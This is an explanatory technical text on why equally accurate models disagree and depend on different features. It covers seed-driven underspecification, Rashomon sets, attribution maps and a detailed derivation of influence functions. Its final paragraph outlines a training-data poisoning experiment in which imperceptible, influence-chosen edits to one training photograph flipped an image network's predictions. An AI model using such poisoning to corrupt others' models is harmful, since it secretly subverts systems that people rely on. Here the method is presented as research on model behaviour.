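A Fisher vector classifier and a deep network differ in many ways, so it may not be surprising if they depend on different features. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained many copies of a model, changing only the random seed. They checked that the copies' scores matched on the ordinary held-out test, then gave them stress tests, which are sets of inputs chosen to check a property that the ordinary test does not.

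In one case study, researchers used different random seeds to train 50 copies of ResNet-50, then a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. The copies had an average accuracy of 75.9% on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's rank on the ordinary test did little to predict its rank on the pixelated images. The seed mattered less when the researchers changed the brightness instead, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points.

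Two copies disagreed on 16% of the ordinary test images on average, well below the 48% maximum possible for models of that accuracy. They disagreed on 51% of images in ObjectNet, which shows familiar kinds of object in varied positions and settings, compared with 25% of the ImageNet images of the same kinds of object. Some of that increase is expected, because the copies were only 26% accurate on ObjectNet, and models that make more mistakes have more chances to make different ones.

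A larger model first trained on a much bigger set of images did better, with 86.2% accuracy on ImageNet and 52% on ObjectNet. Copies of it still disagreed on 25% of the ObjectNet images.

In another case study, D'Amour and colleagues tested for a particular shortcut. They trained the language model BERT from scratch five times with different seeds, then trained 20 copies of each to rate how similar two sentences are in meaning, which gave 100 models. On the ordinary test, each model's ratings had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings.

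The stress test compared sentences such as "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and "a man is walking". A model that does not associate the occupation with either sex should rate the two pairs as equally similar on average. The researchers measured the gap between the two ratings for many occupations and correlated it with the percentage of US workers in each occupation who are women. The correlation was about 0.3 for some models and 0.7 for others. Some models therefore relied on occupational stereotypes far more than others did, but their results on this test were only weakly related to their ordinary scores, with a rank correlation of 0.21.

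This spread also helps to explain why models learn shortcuts. Sometimes a shortcut improves the score on the ordinary test, as when doctors have drawn ink marks around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous. Selecting for the highest score will then tend to produce a model that uses the shortcut, whatever the seed. In the sentence task, however, models with weak stereotypes scored about as well as models with strong ones. Neither the training data nor the ordinary test ruled out either kind, so the seed determined which one the developer got. A developer could therefore choose a model with weaker stereotypes with little loss of accuracy, but would need the stress test to find it.

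### Which random choices matter

D'Amour and colleagues changed the seed as a whole. Apicella and colleagues varied the random choices separately, so their results show which one has the most effect. They trained pools of 100 networks that differed only in their starting values, only in the order of the data or only in the dropout, and a fourth kind of pool in which all three varied. They trained each kind of pool at four batch sizes, which gives 16 pools for each of the five datasets. They used a plain network with two hidden layers for the three datasets of numerical measurements, and a ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, for the two image datasets.

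| Dataset | What the network labels | Average accuracy of each pool | Standard deviation within a pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISOLET | Spoken letters of the alphabet | 85.9–86.4% | 0.8–1.8 points |
| Optical digits | Handwritten digits, 8 by 8 pixels | 95.4–95.9% | 0.3–0.6 points |
| Waveform | Three classes of wave shape | 83.2–84.5% | 0.9–1.3 points |
| Fashion-MNIST | Pictures of clothing | 92.7–93.1% | 0.2–0.3 points |
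| CIFAR-10 | Small colour photographs of ten kinds of object | 85.7–86.8% | 0.3–0.5 points |

On CIFAR-10, ambiguity reached about 50%, even though the networks in a pool had nearly identical accuracy. Two models with 86% accuracy can disagree on at most 28% of inputs, so different pairs of networks must have disagreed about different photographs. On Fashion-MNIST, ambiguity was usually below 20%. For several of the datasets, nearly all the disagreement came from a small group of difficult inputs, but on the two image datasets it was spread more widely.

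When Apicella and colleagues compared different pools of models on numerical data, larger Rashomon sets often had less disagreement. Varying the data order or dropout produced the largest sets and low ambiguity, while varying the starting values produced smaller sets and the highest ambiguity. Within a single pool, disagreement cannot fall as the set grows, because raising the tolerance only adds models.

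The size of a Rashomon set depends on how widely accuracy varies in the pool of models. On ISOLET, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points across different starting values, compared with about 1 point across different data orders or dropout, so fewer of the networks with different starting values came within a fixed distance of the best one. The size of a set doesn't measure how alike its members are. A hundred exact copies of one network would form a Rashomon set of 100 with zero ambiguity, while two networks could form a set of two and disagree on a share of examples up to twice their error rate. Networks that share starting values and differ only in data order or dropout resemble the exact copies, though to a lesser degree.

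When all three choices varied at once, the results for the numerical data were close to those for starting values alone. On the image datasets, the results for the three choices differed much less. Apicella and colleagues point out that they cannot tell whether this is due to the images or the network design, because they never tried both designs on the same data.

### Fifty models for each medical task

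The same kind of disagreement occurs with medical images, where it can affect a patient's treatment. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* covers five collections of images: abdominal CT scans, blood cells, breast ultrasounds, retinal scans and chest X-rays. Its main experiments used 1,000 models, with 50 copies of each of four network designs trained on each collection. All the models started from networks trained on ImageNet, and the 50 copies of a design differed only in the random starting values of the last layer.

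The copies' test scores sometimes varied widely. Accuracy differed by up to 16 percentage points for one design on the breast ultrasounds, but that test has only 156 images. If the best model is wrong on 9.6% of them, the researchers' method counts another as worse only if it is wrong on at least about 21.8%. By this standard, all but two of the 1,000 models were statistically indistinguishable from the best of their group.

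The method is cautious about declaring two models different, because it checks only whether the confidence intervals around their error rates overlap and ignores which images each model got wrong. McNemar's test, which compares the models image by image, found more differences. By this test, for one design on the CT scans, only 12% of the other models were indistinguishable from the best one on the test images. Choosing the best of 50 models after seeing the scores exaggerates this contrast, but the number of models that count as "equally good" clearly depends on the statistical test.

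The share of images on which at least two of the 50 copies disagreed ranged from 1.2%, for one design on the blood cells, to 50%, for another on the breast ultrasounds. In the second case, replacing one copy with another would change a patient's result only about 11% of the time on average. The 50% is the chance that at least one of the other 49 copies would give that patient a different result.

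Disagreement also tended to be lower where accuracy was higher. When the researchers enlarged one design from 5.3 million to 19.5 million parameters, its average accuracy on the breast ultrasounds rose from 84.7% to 89.1%, and the share of images on which all 50 copies agreed rose by 12.8 percentage points. On the X-rays, accuracy did not improve and that share barely changed.

Two copies of a model can give the same answer and both be wrong. On the breast ultrasounds, copies of ResNet-50 were wrong on about 16% of images on average, and two copies disagreed on 10%. Because these images have only two possible labels, exactly one copy is wrong whenever two disagree. Each copy was therefore wrong alone on about 5% of images, and both were wrong on about 11%. Comparing their answers would not reveal those shared mistakes.

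The study compares only the models' answers. It does not test whether models that give a patient the same diagnosis depend on the same part of the scan.

### The same answer from different features

Apicella and colleagues did try to measure this. For pairs of networks in a Rashomon set that had given an input the same label, they compared the $k$ features with the highest scores in each network's attribution map. If $T_k(f,x)$ is the set of those features for network $f$ on input $x$, the overlap between networks $f$ and $g$ is

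$$S_k=\frac{|\,T_k(f,x)\cap T_k(g,x)\,|}{k}$$

The digit images, for example, have 64 pixels, so the top 10% is about six pixels. If two maps have three of their top six in common, the overlap is 50%. Two random rankings of the pixels would overlap by about 10% on average.

On the numerical datasets, overlap was generally lowest between networks with different starting values and higher between those that differed only in data order or dropout. Starting values, which also caused the most disagreement about labels, therefore gave the strongest evidence of decision-basis multiplicity when the labels agreed. On images the differences were smaller, and raising the tolerance hardly changed the overlap. These patterns were similar for all four attribution methods tested and for cut-offs from the top 5% to the top 25% of features.

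However, low overlap does not prove that two networks depend on different features, because attribution methods are unreliable. Apicella and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing an image too slightly for people to see left the prediction the same but substantially altered the attribution map. Different methods can also give different results for the same model.

Lapuschkin and colleagues found that two explanation methods gave different results for the same network, which plays the video game Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball. The network had learned to open a tunnel at the side of the wall so that the ball could bounce around behind it. Layer-wise relevance propagation assigned relevance to the tunnel, but a gradient-based method assigned none. The gradient method measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly, whereas relevance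 propagation divides the output itself among the pixels. Comparing two models with the same method avoids this problem, but the maps may still differ because the method is unstable.

High overlap between two models' heat maps doesn't prove that they rely on the same features either, because a heat map shows which parts of a picture matter but not which property of those parts matters. Bach and colleagues concluded from heat maps of sheep photographs that the Fisher vector classifier depended on the wool's texture and the network on the animal's outline. They could infer this because the network's map was strongest along the sheep's edge. If both maps had covered the whole animal, they would have overlapped almost completely, and the researchers would have needed to change the texture while keeping the outline to tell the models apart.

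One way to check a heat map is to alter the picture and see how much the classifier's score falls. Bach and colleagues replaced parts of each picture with random content, starting with the parts that the map rated most relevant. The score of the Fisher vector classifier fell faster than when they replaced parts in a random order, so the maps identified areas that the classifier depended on. This tests the maps for one model in general but does not show whether a second model depends on the same thing.

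Removing the watermark is a stronger test of that difference because the result does not depend on any attribution method. The same edit changed one model's answer and left the other's almost unchanged. Adding the watermark to the picture of a car then produced the answer "horse" with no horse in the picture. But an edit tests only the feature someone thinks to change, and the researchers looked for a watermark because the heat map was strongest in the corner.

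## How does an influence function trace a prediction back to training examples?

An influence function estimates, without retraining the model, how a prediction would change if one training example counted slightly more. An investigator can repeat this for each example to find out what the prediction depends on in the training data, whereas heat maps and edited pictures show what it depends on in the input.

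### From regression to classifiers

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, credit the statistician Frank Hampel with introducing the influence function in 1974. Hampel worked in robust statistics, which studies how far a few unusual observations can distort a result. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, measured an observation's effect by removing it, refitting the regression and checking how far the coefficients moved.

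One of Cook's examples relates employment to six economic variables, with one observation for each year from 1947 to 1962. The 1951 observation had the largest effect on the coefficients, but the 1956 observation had the largest error relative to the error expected for that observation. A model's error on an example is therefore a poor guide to how much the example affects the model.

In *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression*, Cook and Weisberg (1980) warned that a fitted model may reflect the peculiarities of a few cases better than the overall pattern. Data sets were small then, and Koh and Liang mention one from that article with 24 observations and 10 parameters. Koh and Liang took the central formula for their own work on modern classifiers from a later book, *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (Cook and Weisberg, 1982).

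### Deriving the formula

Write $R(\theta)$ for the average training loss and $\hat\theta$ for the parameters that minimise it. Each of the $n$ training examples has a weight of $1/n$ in this average. Adding a small amount $\epsilon$ to the weight of one example $z$ changes what training minimises to

$$R(\theta)+\epsilon L(z,\theta)$$

Call the new minimum $\hat\theta_\epsilon$. Setting $\epsilon=1/n$ counts the example twice, and setting $\epsilon=-1/n$ removes it.

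At a minimum, the gradient is zero, because otherwise a small step could lower the loss further. So the new parameters satisfy

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon)=0$$

where $\nabla$ denotes the gradient with respect to the parameters. This equation is usually too hard to solve exactly, but for a small $\epsilon$ the new parameters are close to the old ones. Let $\Delta=\hat\theta_\epsilon-\hat\theta$ be the change. Over such a short distance, each gradient changes almost in proportion to $\Delta$:

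$$\nabla R(\hat\theta)+H\Delta+\epsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)+\epsilon\nabla^2L(z,\hat\theta)\Delta\approx 0$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian of the average loss, which records how its gradient changes as the parameters change, and $\nabla^2L(z,\hat\theta)$ is the same thing for the loss on $z$ alone. The first term is zero, because $\hat\theta$ minimises the original loss. The last term multiplies two small quantities, $\epsilon$ and $\Delta$, so the derivation drops it. Solving what remains gives $\Delta\approx-\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$, where multiplying by $H^{-1}$ reverses the effect of multiplying by $H$. The rate at which the parameters change as $z$ gains weight is therefore

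$$\left.\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

To get from the parameters to a prediction, multiply each parameter's rate of change by the rate at which the test loss changes with that parameter, and add up the products:

$$\mathcal I(z,z_{\text{test}})=-\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

This is the influence of the training example $z$ on the loss at the test example $z_{\text{test}}$. If it is positive, giving $z$ more weight would raise the test loss, so $z$ is harmful for that test example. If it is negative, $z$ is helpful. Multiplying the influence by $-1/n$ estimates how much removing $z$ would change the test loss. Koh and Liang plot the influence with its sign reversed, so helpful examples have positive values in their charts.

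*Better Hessians Matter* (2025) describes the method for any measurement of the model at a test input, not just the loss. The measurement could be the model's score for one label, for example, and its gradient would replace the gradient of the test loss.

Koh and Liang assume that the average loss curves upwards in every direction, which guarantees a single minimum, and that training has reached it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) derive the same formula from the implicit function theorem, for which a local minimum is enough if the gradient changes smoothly near it and $H$ has an inverse. For small enough $\epsilon$, the minimum then moves smoothly, and the formula gives its initial direction and speed.

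### What the Hessian does

In a model with one parameter, the Hessian is a single number, the curvature of the loss. Near a narrow minimum, the slope changes quickly, so a small shift in the parameter balances the extra weight on an example. Near a broad minimum, the parameter has to move further. Dividing by the curvature accounts for this difference.

With more parameters, the Hessian is a square table. The entry in row $j$ and column $k$ is the rate at which the $j$th entry of the gradient changes as the $k$th parameter increases. Take three training inputs, $(2,1)$, $(1,2)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and a model that outputs $wx_1+vx_2$. If the loss is half the squared error, the Hessian is the average over the three inputs of the products of their features:

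$$H=\begin{pmatrix}2&5/3\\5/3&2\end{pmatrix}$$

Increasing both weights by the same amount changes all three outputs substantially, and the curvature in that direction is 11/3. Increasing $w$ and reducing $v$ by the same amount changes the first two outputs only a little and the third not at all, so the curvature is 1/3. A gradient of a given size therefore moves the weights eleven times as far in the second direction as in the first. Koh and Liang describe this in terms of the "resistance" of the other training examples, which is weaker in a direction of low curvature because moving the parameters that way barely increases the loss on those examples.

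Leaving the Hessian out can give an influence the wrong sign. Koh and Liang showed this with logistic regression, a linear classifier that converts a weighted sum into a probability. They trained it to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s. Pixel values are never negative, so without the Hessian every training image of a 7 appears helpful for a test image of a 7, and every 1 appears harmful. With the full formula, many of the 7s were harmful. By the model's measure, these were very different from the test image, so training on them made the model less likely to label that image a 7.

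Influence also depends on the gradient of the training example. In logistic regression, this gradient is proportional to the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. An example that the model already labels correctly with high confidence therefore has a gradient near zero and little influence, however closely it resembles the test image.

### Two models with the same output

Now give the three training inputs labels, and fit a separate model to each feature.

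| Training example | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Label $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| C | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Model P outputs $wx_1$ and model Q outputs $vx_2$. Neither has a constant term, and both use half the squared error as their loss. The best weight for P is the sum of $x_1y$ divided by the sum of $x_1^2$:

$$w=\frac{2+1+1}{4+1+1}=\frac{4}{6}=\frac23$$

The sums for Q are $1+2+1=4$ and $1+4+1=6$, so $v$ is also 2/3. Both models output 2/3 at the test point $(1,1)$. They also have the same training loss, because each is off by exactly 1/3 on every training label. But at $(1,0)$, P outputs 2/3 and Q outputs 0.

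Removing A makes the outputs of P and Q at $(1,1)$ differ. The best weight for P becomes $(1+1)/(1+1)=1$, so its output rises from 0.67 to 1. The best weight for Q becomes $(2+1)/(4+1)=0.6$, so its output falls to 0.6.

The influence formula gets both directions right without refitting. Each model has one weight, so its Hessian is the average squared feature, which is $6/3=2$ for both. The gradient of the loss on A is the error multiplied by the feature. P outputs 4/3 for A, which is 1/3 too high, so its gradient is $\tfrac13\times2=\tfrac23$. Q outputs 2/3, which is 1/3 too low, so its gradient is $-\tfrac13\times1=-\tfrac13$. Dividing by the Hessian and reversing the sign gives the rate of change of each weight:

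$$\frac{dw}{d\epsilon}=-\frac{2/3}{2}=-\frac13\qquad\qquad\frac{dv}{d\epsilon}=-\frac{-1/3}{2}=\frac16$$

Removing A means setting $\epsilon=-1/3$. The estimated change is therefore $+1/9$, or 0.11, for P and $-1/18$, or about −0.06, for Q. At $(1,1)$, the output equals the weight, so these are also the estimated changes in output. The same calculation for the other two examples gives:

| Example removed | P: estimated change | P: actual change | Q: estimated change | Q: actual change |
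|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.11 | +0.33 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| B | −0.06 | −0.07 | +0.11 | +0.33 |
| C | −0.06 | −0.07 | −0.06 | −0.07 |

A and B swap roles between the two models, while C has the same role in both. P needs a weight of only 1/2 to fit A exactly, but a weight of 1 to fit B or C, so A lowers P's weight. In Q, B lowers the weight instead.

If the correct label at $(1,1)$ is +1, both outputs are too low, and the gradient of the test loss is −1/3 for each model. The influence of A on the test loss is then

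$$-\left(-\tfrac13\right)\times\tfrac12\times\tfrac23=+\tfrac19\ \text{ for P}\qquad\text{and}\qquad-\left(-\tfrac13\right)\times\tfrac12\times\left(-\tfrac13\right)=-\tfrac1{18}\ \text{ for Q}$$

The same training example is harmful for P and helpful for Q, even though the two models have the same output and loss at the test point.

### Why the estimate for P is too small

For Q, the estimated effect of removing A is close to the actual one. For P, the estimate is a rise of 0.11, a third of the actual rise of 0.33. This is because the derivation dropped the term $\epsilon\nabla^2L(z,\hat\theta)\Delta$, which is negligible for a small change in weight but not for a complete removal. Keeping the term gives

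$$\left(H+\epsilon\nabla^2L(z,\hat\theta)\right)\Delta=-\epsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

For A in P, $H$ is 2, $\nabla^2L$ is $2^2=4$ and $\epsilon$ is −1/3, so the bracket is $2-\tfrac43=\tfrac23$. The right side is $\tfrac13\times\tfrac23=\tfrac29$. Dividing it by the bracket gives $\Delta=\tfrac13$, which equals the actual change.

A contributes 4 of the 6 units in P's sum of squares, so removing it cuts the curvature to a third. The influence formula still divides by the curvature with A included, so the weight moves three times as far as the formula predicts. In Q, A contributes 1 of the 6 units, so removing it lowers the curvature by only a sixth.

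The formula is much more accurate for the small changes it describes. If A loses a tenth of its weight, P's output rises by 0.012, and the estimate is 0.011. If A loses half its weight, the output rises by 0.083, and the estimate is 0.056.

The estimate can be exact even when the change is large. Koh and Liang also use the formula to estimate the effect of altering a training example, by moving training weight from the original to the altered version. Suppose A's label changes from +1 to −1. P's gradient on A rises from 2/3 to 14/3, an increase of 4, so the estimated change in P's weight is $-\tfrac13\times\tfrac42=-\tfrac23$. This gives an estimated new weight of zero, and refitting gives the same result, $(-2+1+1)/6=0$. The estimate is exact because the curvature of a squared loss depends on the features and not on the labels.

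For linear regression, Cook gives a formula for the exact effect of a removal, which needs only quantities from the original fit. If $X$ is the table of all training inputs, with one row per example, and $r_i$ is the label of example $i$ minus the model's output, then removing the example changes the coefficients by

$$-\frac{(X^{\top}X)^{-1}x_i\,r_i}{1-h_i}\qquad\text{where}\qquad h_i=x_i^{\top}(X^{\top}X)^{-1}x_i$$

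Statisticians call $h_i$ the example's leverage. It lies between 0 and 1, and for a model with one weight it is the example's share of the sum of squares. The numerator is the influence estimate, and dividing it by $1-h_i$ corrects it. This correction multiplies the estimate for A by 3 in P, where A's leverage is 2/3, and by 1.2 in Q, where its leverage is 1/6.

Rubinstein and Hopkins extend this correction to other models, including logistic regression. They estimate the effect of removing a group of examples by adding up the corrected estimates for each one. They tested this method on five classification tasks with images, text and sound, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples and refitting the model each time. The uncorrected estimates were usually too small, while the corrected ones were close to the actual changes.

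One task was to tell dogs from fish, using 2,048 features and 1,800 photographs. When features outnumber examples, a single photograph can account for much of the curvature in some direction. The uncorrected estimates became accurate only when the researchers added a strong penalty on large weights, which adds curvature that does not depend on any photograph.

Because leverage varies between examples, the uncorrected estimates are too small by different factors, which can put them in the wrong order. In P, the estimated effect of A is twice that of B, but A's actual effect is five times B's. Rubinstein and Hopkins found that in a task with cats and dogs, the uncorrected estimates put the removed groups in the wrong order.

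### Computing influence without inverting the Hessian

A model with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, and the time needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of parameters. Koh and Liang avoid building the Hessian by using Hessian-vector products. A Hessian-vector product $Hv$ is the Hessian multiplied by a list of numbers $v$, one for each parameter. It gives the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction $v$. For one training example, a program can compute it in about the time it takes to compute a gradient.

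The influence formula uses $H^{-1}v$, where $v$ is the gradient of the test loss. This is the list of numbers $t$ for which $Ht=v$. It also minimises $\tfrac12t^{\top}Ht-v^{\top}t$, so the standard conjugate gradient method can find it by improving a guess step by step. Each step requires multiplying $H$ by one list of numbers, but computing that product exactly means going through all the training examples.

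A faster method repeats the update

$$t_{\text{new}}=v+(I-H)\,t_{\text{old}}$$

where $I$ leaves a list unchanged when it multiplies it. With a single parameter, $H=0.5$ and $v=1$, the values are 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching the correct answer of 2. If the curvature is too large for the values to settle, the researchers first scale down the loss. At each step, the program replaces $H$ with the Hessian for one randomly chosen training example, which is right on average. Running the whole procedure several times and averaging the results reduces the random error.

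The program does this once for each test example, then multiplies the result by the gradient of every training example in turn. Explaining a thousand predictions therefore requires running the procedure a thousand times, a drawback that *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) points out. *LoRIF* (2026) identifies another drawback for large data sets, that the program must either store the gradient of every training example or compute it again for each new query.

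These methods also need $H$ to have an inverse. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) explains that the Hessians of deep networks have no inverse, because the parameters can move in some directions without changing the loss. If training stopped before reaching a minimum, the loss may also curve downwards in some directions. A common remedy, called damping, adds a small number $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction.

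Many researchers also replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which Barez and colleagues define as

$$G=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}J_i^{\top}H_iJ_i$$

Here $J_i$ is the derivative of the model's outputs for example $i$ with respect to the parameters, and $H_i$ is the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. For common losses, $G$ has no negative curvature, so adding any positive $\lambda$ makes it invertible. For P and Q, $G$ equals the Hessian because their outputs are linear in their weights.

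In a large network, $G$ is as big as the Hessian, so programs approximate it too. One method, K-FAC, treats each layer separately and replaces that layer's part of $G$ with two much smaller matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, it stores two million numbers instead of a trillion.

### The 2017 checks against retraining

Koh and Liang tested the estimates by removing training examples one at a time and retraining the model. They first used a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters, trained on 55,000 MNIST images to sort digits into ten classes. They chose a test image that the model got wrong, calculated the influence of every training image on the loss for that test image, and retrained the model once without each of the 500 images with the largest influence, positive or negative. The estimated and actual changes in loss matched closely.

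The conditions favoured the method because the loss had a single minimum and, with about seven images per parameter, an average image accounted for only a small share of the curvature. The faster way of computing $H^{-1}v$ was also accurate with ten runs of 5,000 steps each, fewer total steps than there were training images. A single run gave noisier estimates but still identified the most influential images.

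Support vector machines required a change to the calculation. Their loss, the hinge loss, falls in a straight line as an example moves to the correct side of the boundary, and is zero once the example is far enough across. A straight line has no curvature, so the Hessian contains no information about how close an example is to the point where the loss becomes zero. For a linear support vector machine trained on 1s and 7s, the estimates were much too large. Koh and Liang kept the trained model but used a slightly rounded version of the loss to calculate influence. For the 100 most influential images, the new estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual changes.

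The hardest test was a convolutional network that classified the ten digits. To make repeated training practical, the researchers used a tenth of the training images and a network with 2,616 parameters. After 500,000 steps, the network had not reached a minimum and its Hessian had some negative curvature, so they used damping with $\lambda=0.01$. For the 100 most influential images, the correlation between estimated and actual changes in loss was 0.86.

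That correlation shows that larger estimates tended to go with larger actual changes, but not that the estimates were the right size. If every estimate were a third of the true value, as it is for A in P, the correlation would still be 1. After removing each image, Koh and Liang continued training from the existing parameters for 30,000 steps instead of starting from random ones. So the check also does not show how well the estimates predict the result of training from scratch, which could end at a different minimum.

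## What did influence show when a neural network and a support vector machine agreed?

Koh and Liang took a photograph of a fish that a neural network and a support vector machine both labelled correctly and estimated how much each training photograph had influenced each model's prediction. The support vector machine depended mainly on training photographs with similar pixels. Pixel similarity mattered much less for the network, and some of the training photographs that helped it most were of dogs.

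### The two models

Both models learned from the same 900 photographs of dogs and 900 of fish. The network was Inception v3 with every layer frozen except the top one, so training changed only the top layer's parameters. The frozen layers turn a photograph into 2,048 numbers, called features, and the top layer is a logistic regression on these features.

The support vector machine worked directly on the pixels. It gives each photograph a score, which is positive for "fish" and negative for "dog". Let $y$ be the correct label, +1 for fish and −1 for dog, and let $s$ be $y$ times the score, so that $s$ is positive when the classification is correct. Training minimises the average hinge loss, $\max(0,\,1-s)$, plus a penalty on large weights. A photograph has no loss only if it is classified correctly by a margin of at least 1. For example, a photograph with $s=1.5$ has no loss, one with $s=0.6$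 has a loss of 0.4, and a misclassified one with $s=-1$ has a loss of 2.

As lecture notes from Duke University explain, a training example that is correct by more than this margin has no influence on the trained machine. The remaining examples, called support vectors, determine the score of a new photograph $x$:

$$f(x)=b+\sum_i a_i\,y_i\,K(x_i,x)$$

Here $b$ is a constant and $a_i \ge 0$ is the weight of support vector $x_i$. The kernel function $K$ measures how similar two photographs are. Each support vector raises the score of photographs similar to it if it shows a fish, and lowers their score if it shows a dog.

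Koh and Liang used a radial basis function (RBF) kernel:

$$K(x_i,x)=\exp(-\gamma d^2)$$

The distance $d$ between two photographs is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between pixel values at the same position. The constant $\gamma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. At the distance where $\gamma d^2=1$, the similarity is 0.37. At twice that distance, $\gamma d^2$ is 4 and the similarity is 0.018, and at three times the distance it is about 0.0001. If a fish photograph is at the first distance and a dog photograph with the same weight is at the second, the fish adds about twenty times as much to the score as the dog subtracts.

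This kind of similarity has little to do with what a photograph shows. Moving a striped fish slightly to one side can put its dark stripes where its light ones were, which changes the pixel values a lot even though the photograph still shows the same fish.

### Calculating influence for the support vector machine

As with the linear machine described earlier, Koh and Liang calculated influence with a smoothed hinge loss, which rounds off the corner at $s=1$:

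$$\text{SmoothHinge}(s,t)=t\log\!\left(1+e^{(1-s)/t}\right)$$

A smaller $t$ gives a sharper corner. The experiment used $t=0.001$, for which the curve is almost indistinguishable from the hinge. Its curvature is $1/(4t)$, or 250, at $s=1$, but below 0.05 at $s=0.99$ or $s=1.01$. The support vectors that lie exactly on the margin therefore supply nearly all the curvature. This curvature strongly limits changes to their own scores, an effect that a calculation with the original hinge loss would miss.

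The close match with retraining described earlier was for a linear support vector machine on handwritten digits, where the correlation was still 0.91 at $t=0.1$. Koh and Liang do not report this check for the RBF support vector machine on photographs.

An RBF kernel also corresponds to a linear classifier with infinitely many features, so nobody can write out its Hessian. The calculation has to use the similarities between training photographs instead, which fit in an 1,800 by 1,800 table. *A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models* (Sun and Valaee, 2026) develops a calculation of this kind, in which the amount of computation depends on the number of training examples rather than the number of parameters. It applies only to models that a linear approximation describes well.

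### The results for one fish

Koh and Liang plotted the influence of every training photograph against its squared pixel distance from the test photograph. For the support vector machine, influence shrank almost to zero as distance grew. Nearby photographs of fish were mostly helpful, and nearby photographs of dogs were mostly harmful.

Influence was much less closely related to pixel distance in the network than in the support vector machine. Images of both fish and dogs could help or harm the prediction. One of the most helpful dog images was very unlike the test fish by the network's measure.

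The researchers also showed the two most helpful training photographs for each model. They concluded that the network had learned the distinctive look of clownfish, while the support vector machine had matched photographs superficially.

### Why nearby fish help and nearby dogs harm

For both models, the influence of a training photograph $x$ on the test loss has the form

$$\mathcal I=-\,y_{\text{test}}\,y\;g_{\text{test}}\,g\;S(x_{\text{test}},x)$$

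The factors $g_{\text{test}}$ and $g$, which are never negative, measure how steeply the loss falls as the model's score for each photograph improves. For the network, each is the probability it assigns to the wrong label. For the support vector machine, each is close to 1 for a photograph inside the margin or on the wrong side, and close to 0 for one well beyond the margin. The last factor, $S$, is the product of the two photographs' features, weighted by the inverse Hessian.

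The test photograph shows a fish, so $y_{\text{test}}=+1$, and the sign of the influence depends only on the training label and on $S$:

| Training photograph | Sign of $S$ | Influence on the test loss | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | Positive | Negative | Helpful |
| Fish | Negative | Positive | Harmful |
| Dog | Positive | Positive | Harmful |
| Dog | Negative | Negative | Helpful |

If $S$ were the RBF similarity, it would always be positive. Every fish with any influence would then be helpful and every such dog harmful, and the effect would fade quickly with distance. Koh and Liang found something close to this, and they compare the machine to a soft version of the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a photograph the label of the training photographs closest to it.

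They wrote "mostly", though, and the Hessian can account for the exceptions. Suppose a training fish lies at distance $2d$ from the test fish, where $\gamma d^2=1$, and a support vector on the margin lies halfway between them. Extra weight on the training fish would raise the test fish's score by 0.018 and the support vector's score by 0.37. But training resists changes to the support vector's score. If it fully cancels the rise of 0.37, it also lowers the test fish's score by $0.37\times0.37$, or about 0.135, because the similarity between the test fish and the support vector is 0.37. The net change in the test fish's score is about −0.12, so the distant fish is harmful.

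### How a photograph of a dog can help

Inception's features, like the pixel values of the handwritten digits, are never negative, so a negative $S$ can come only from the Hessian. For example, suppose there are only two features, the first measuring stripes and the second measuring fur-like texture. The test fish has features $(2,1)$ and a training dog has $(1,2)$. Their ordinary dot product is $2\times1+1\times2=4$.

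Now suppose the Hessian is the one from the earlier two-feature example, with a curvature of 11/3 when both weights rise together and 1/3 when one rises as the other falls. The fish and the dog are alike in having plenty of both features, which accounts for 4.5 of the product. They differ in which feature is stronger, which accounts for −0.5. Dividing each part by its curvature gives

$$S=\frac{4.5}{11/3}-\frac{0.5}{1/3}=1.23-1.5=-0.27$$

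Changing both weights together would raise the loss on the other training photographs much more than changing the contrast between stripes and fur would, so what the two animals have in common counts less toward influence and their difference counts more.

Giving the dog more weight in training raises the stripe weight by 1.09 units for every 1.91 units it lowers the fur weight. This lowers the dog's score by $3.82-1.09=2.73$ units, as training on a dog should. It also raises the test fish's score by $2\times1.09-1.91=0.27$ units, because the fish has more stripes than fur, so the dog helps the network label the fish correctly. A training fish with the same features as the dog would change both weights in the opposite direction and be harmful.

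Real features rarely have such simple meanings, and there are 2,048 of them. But the same arithmetic explains how a dog image that contrasts with the test fish image can be more helpful than many fish images.

The network's influences also follow pixel distance less closely because a small change in pixels can produce a large change in features. In another experiment with this network, Koh and Liang altered training photographs too slightly for anyone to see. Measured in pixels, the changes were less than 1% of the average distance between a training photograph and the centre of its class, but measured in features they were about as large as that average distance. By comparison, changing a distance by 1% changes an RBF kernel similarity of 0.37 by less than 0.01.

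The same experiment gives some evidence from retraining that the network's predictions depend on individual training photographs. For each of the 591 test photographs that the network had labelled correctly, Koh and Liang used influence to choose an alteration to one of the 1,800 training photographs, then retrained the top layer. This reversed the network's answer for 335 of the 591.

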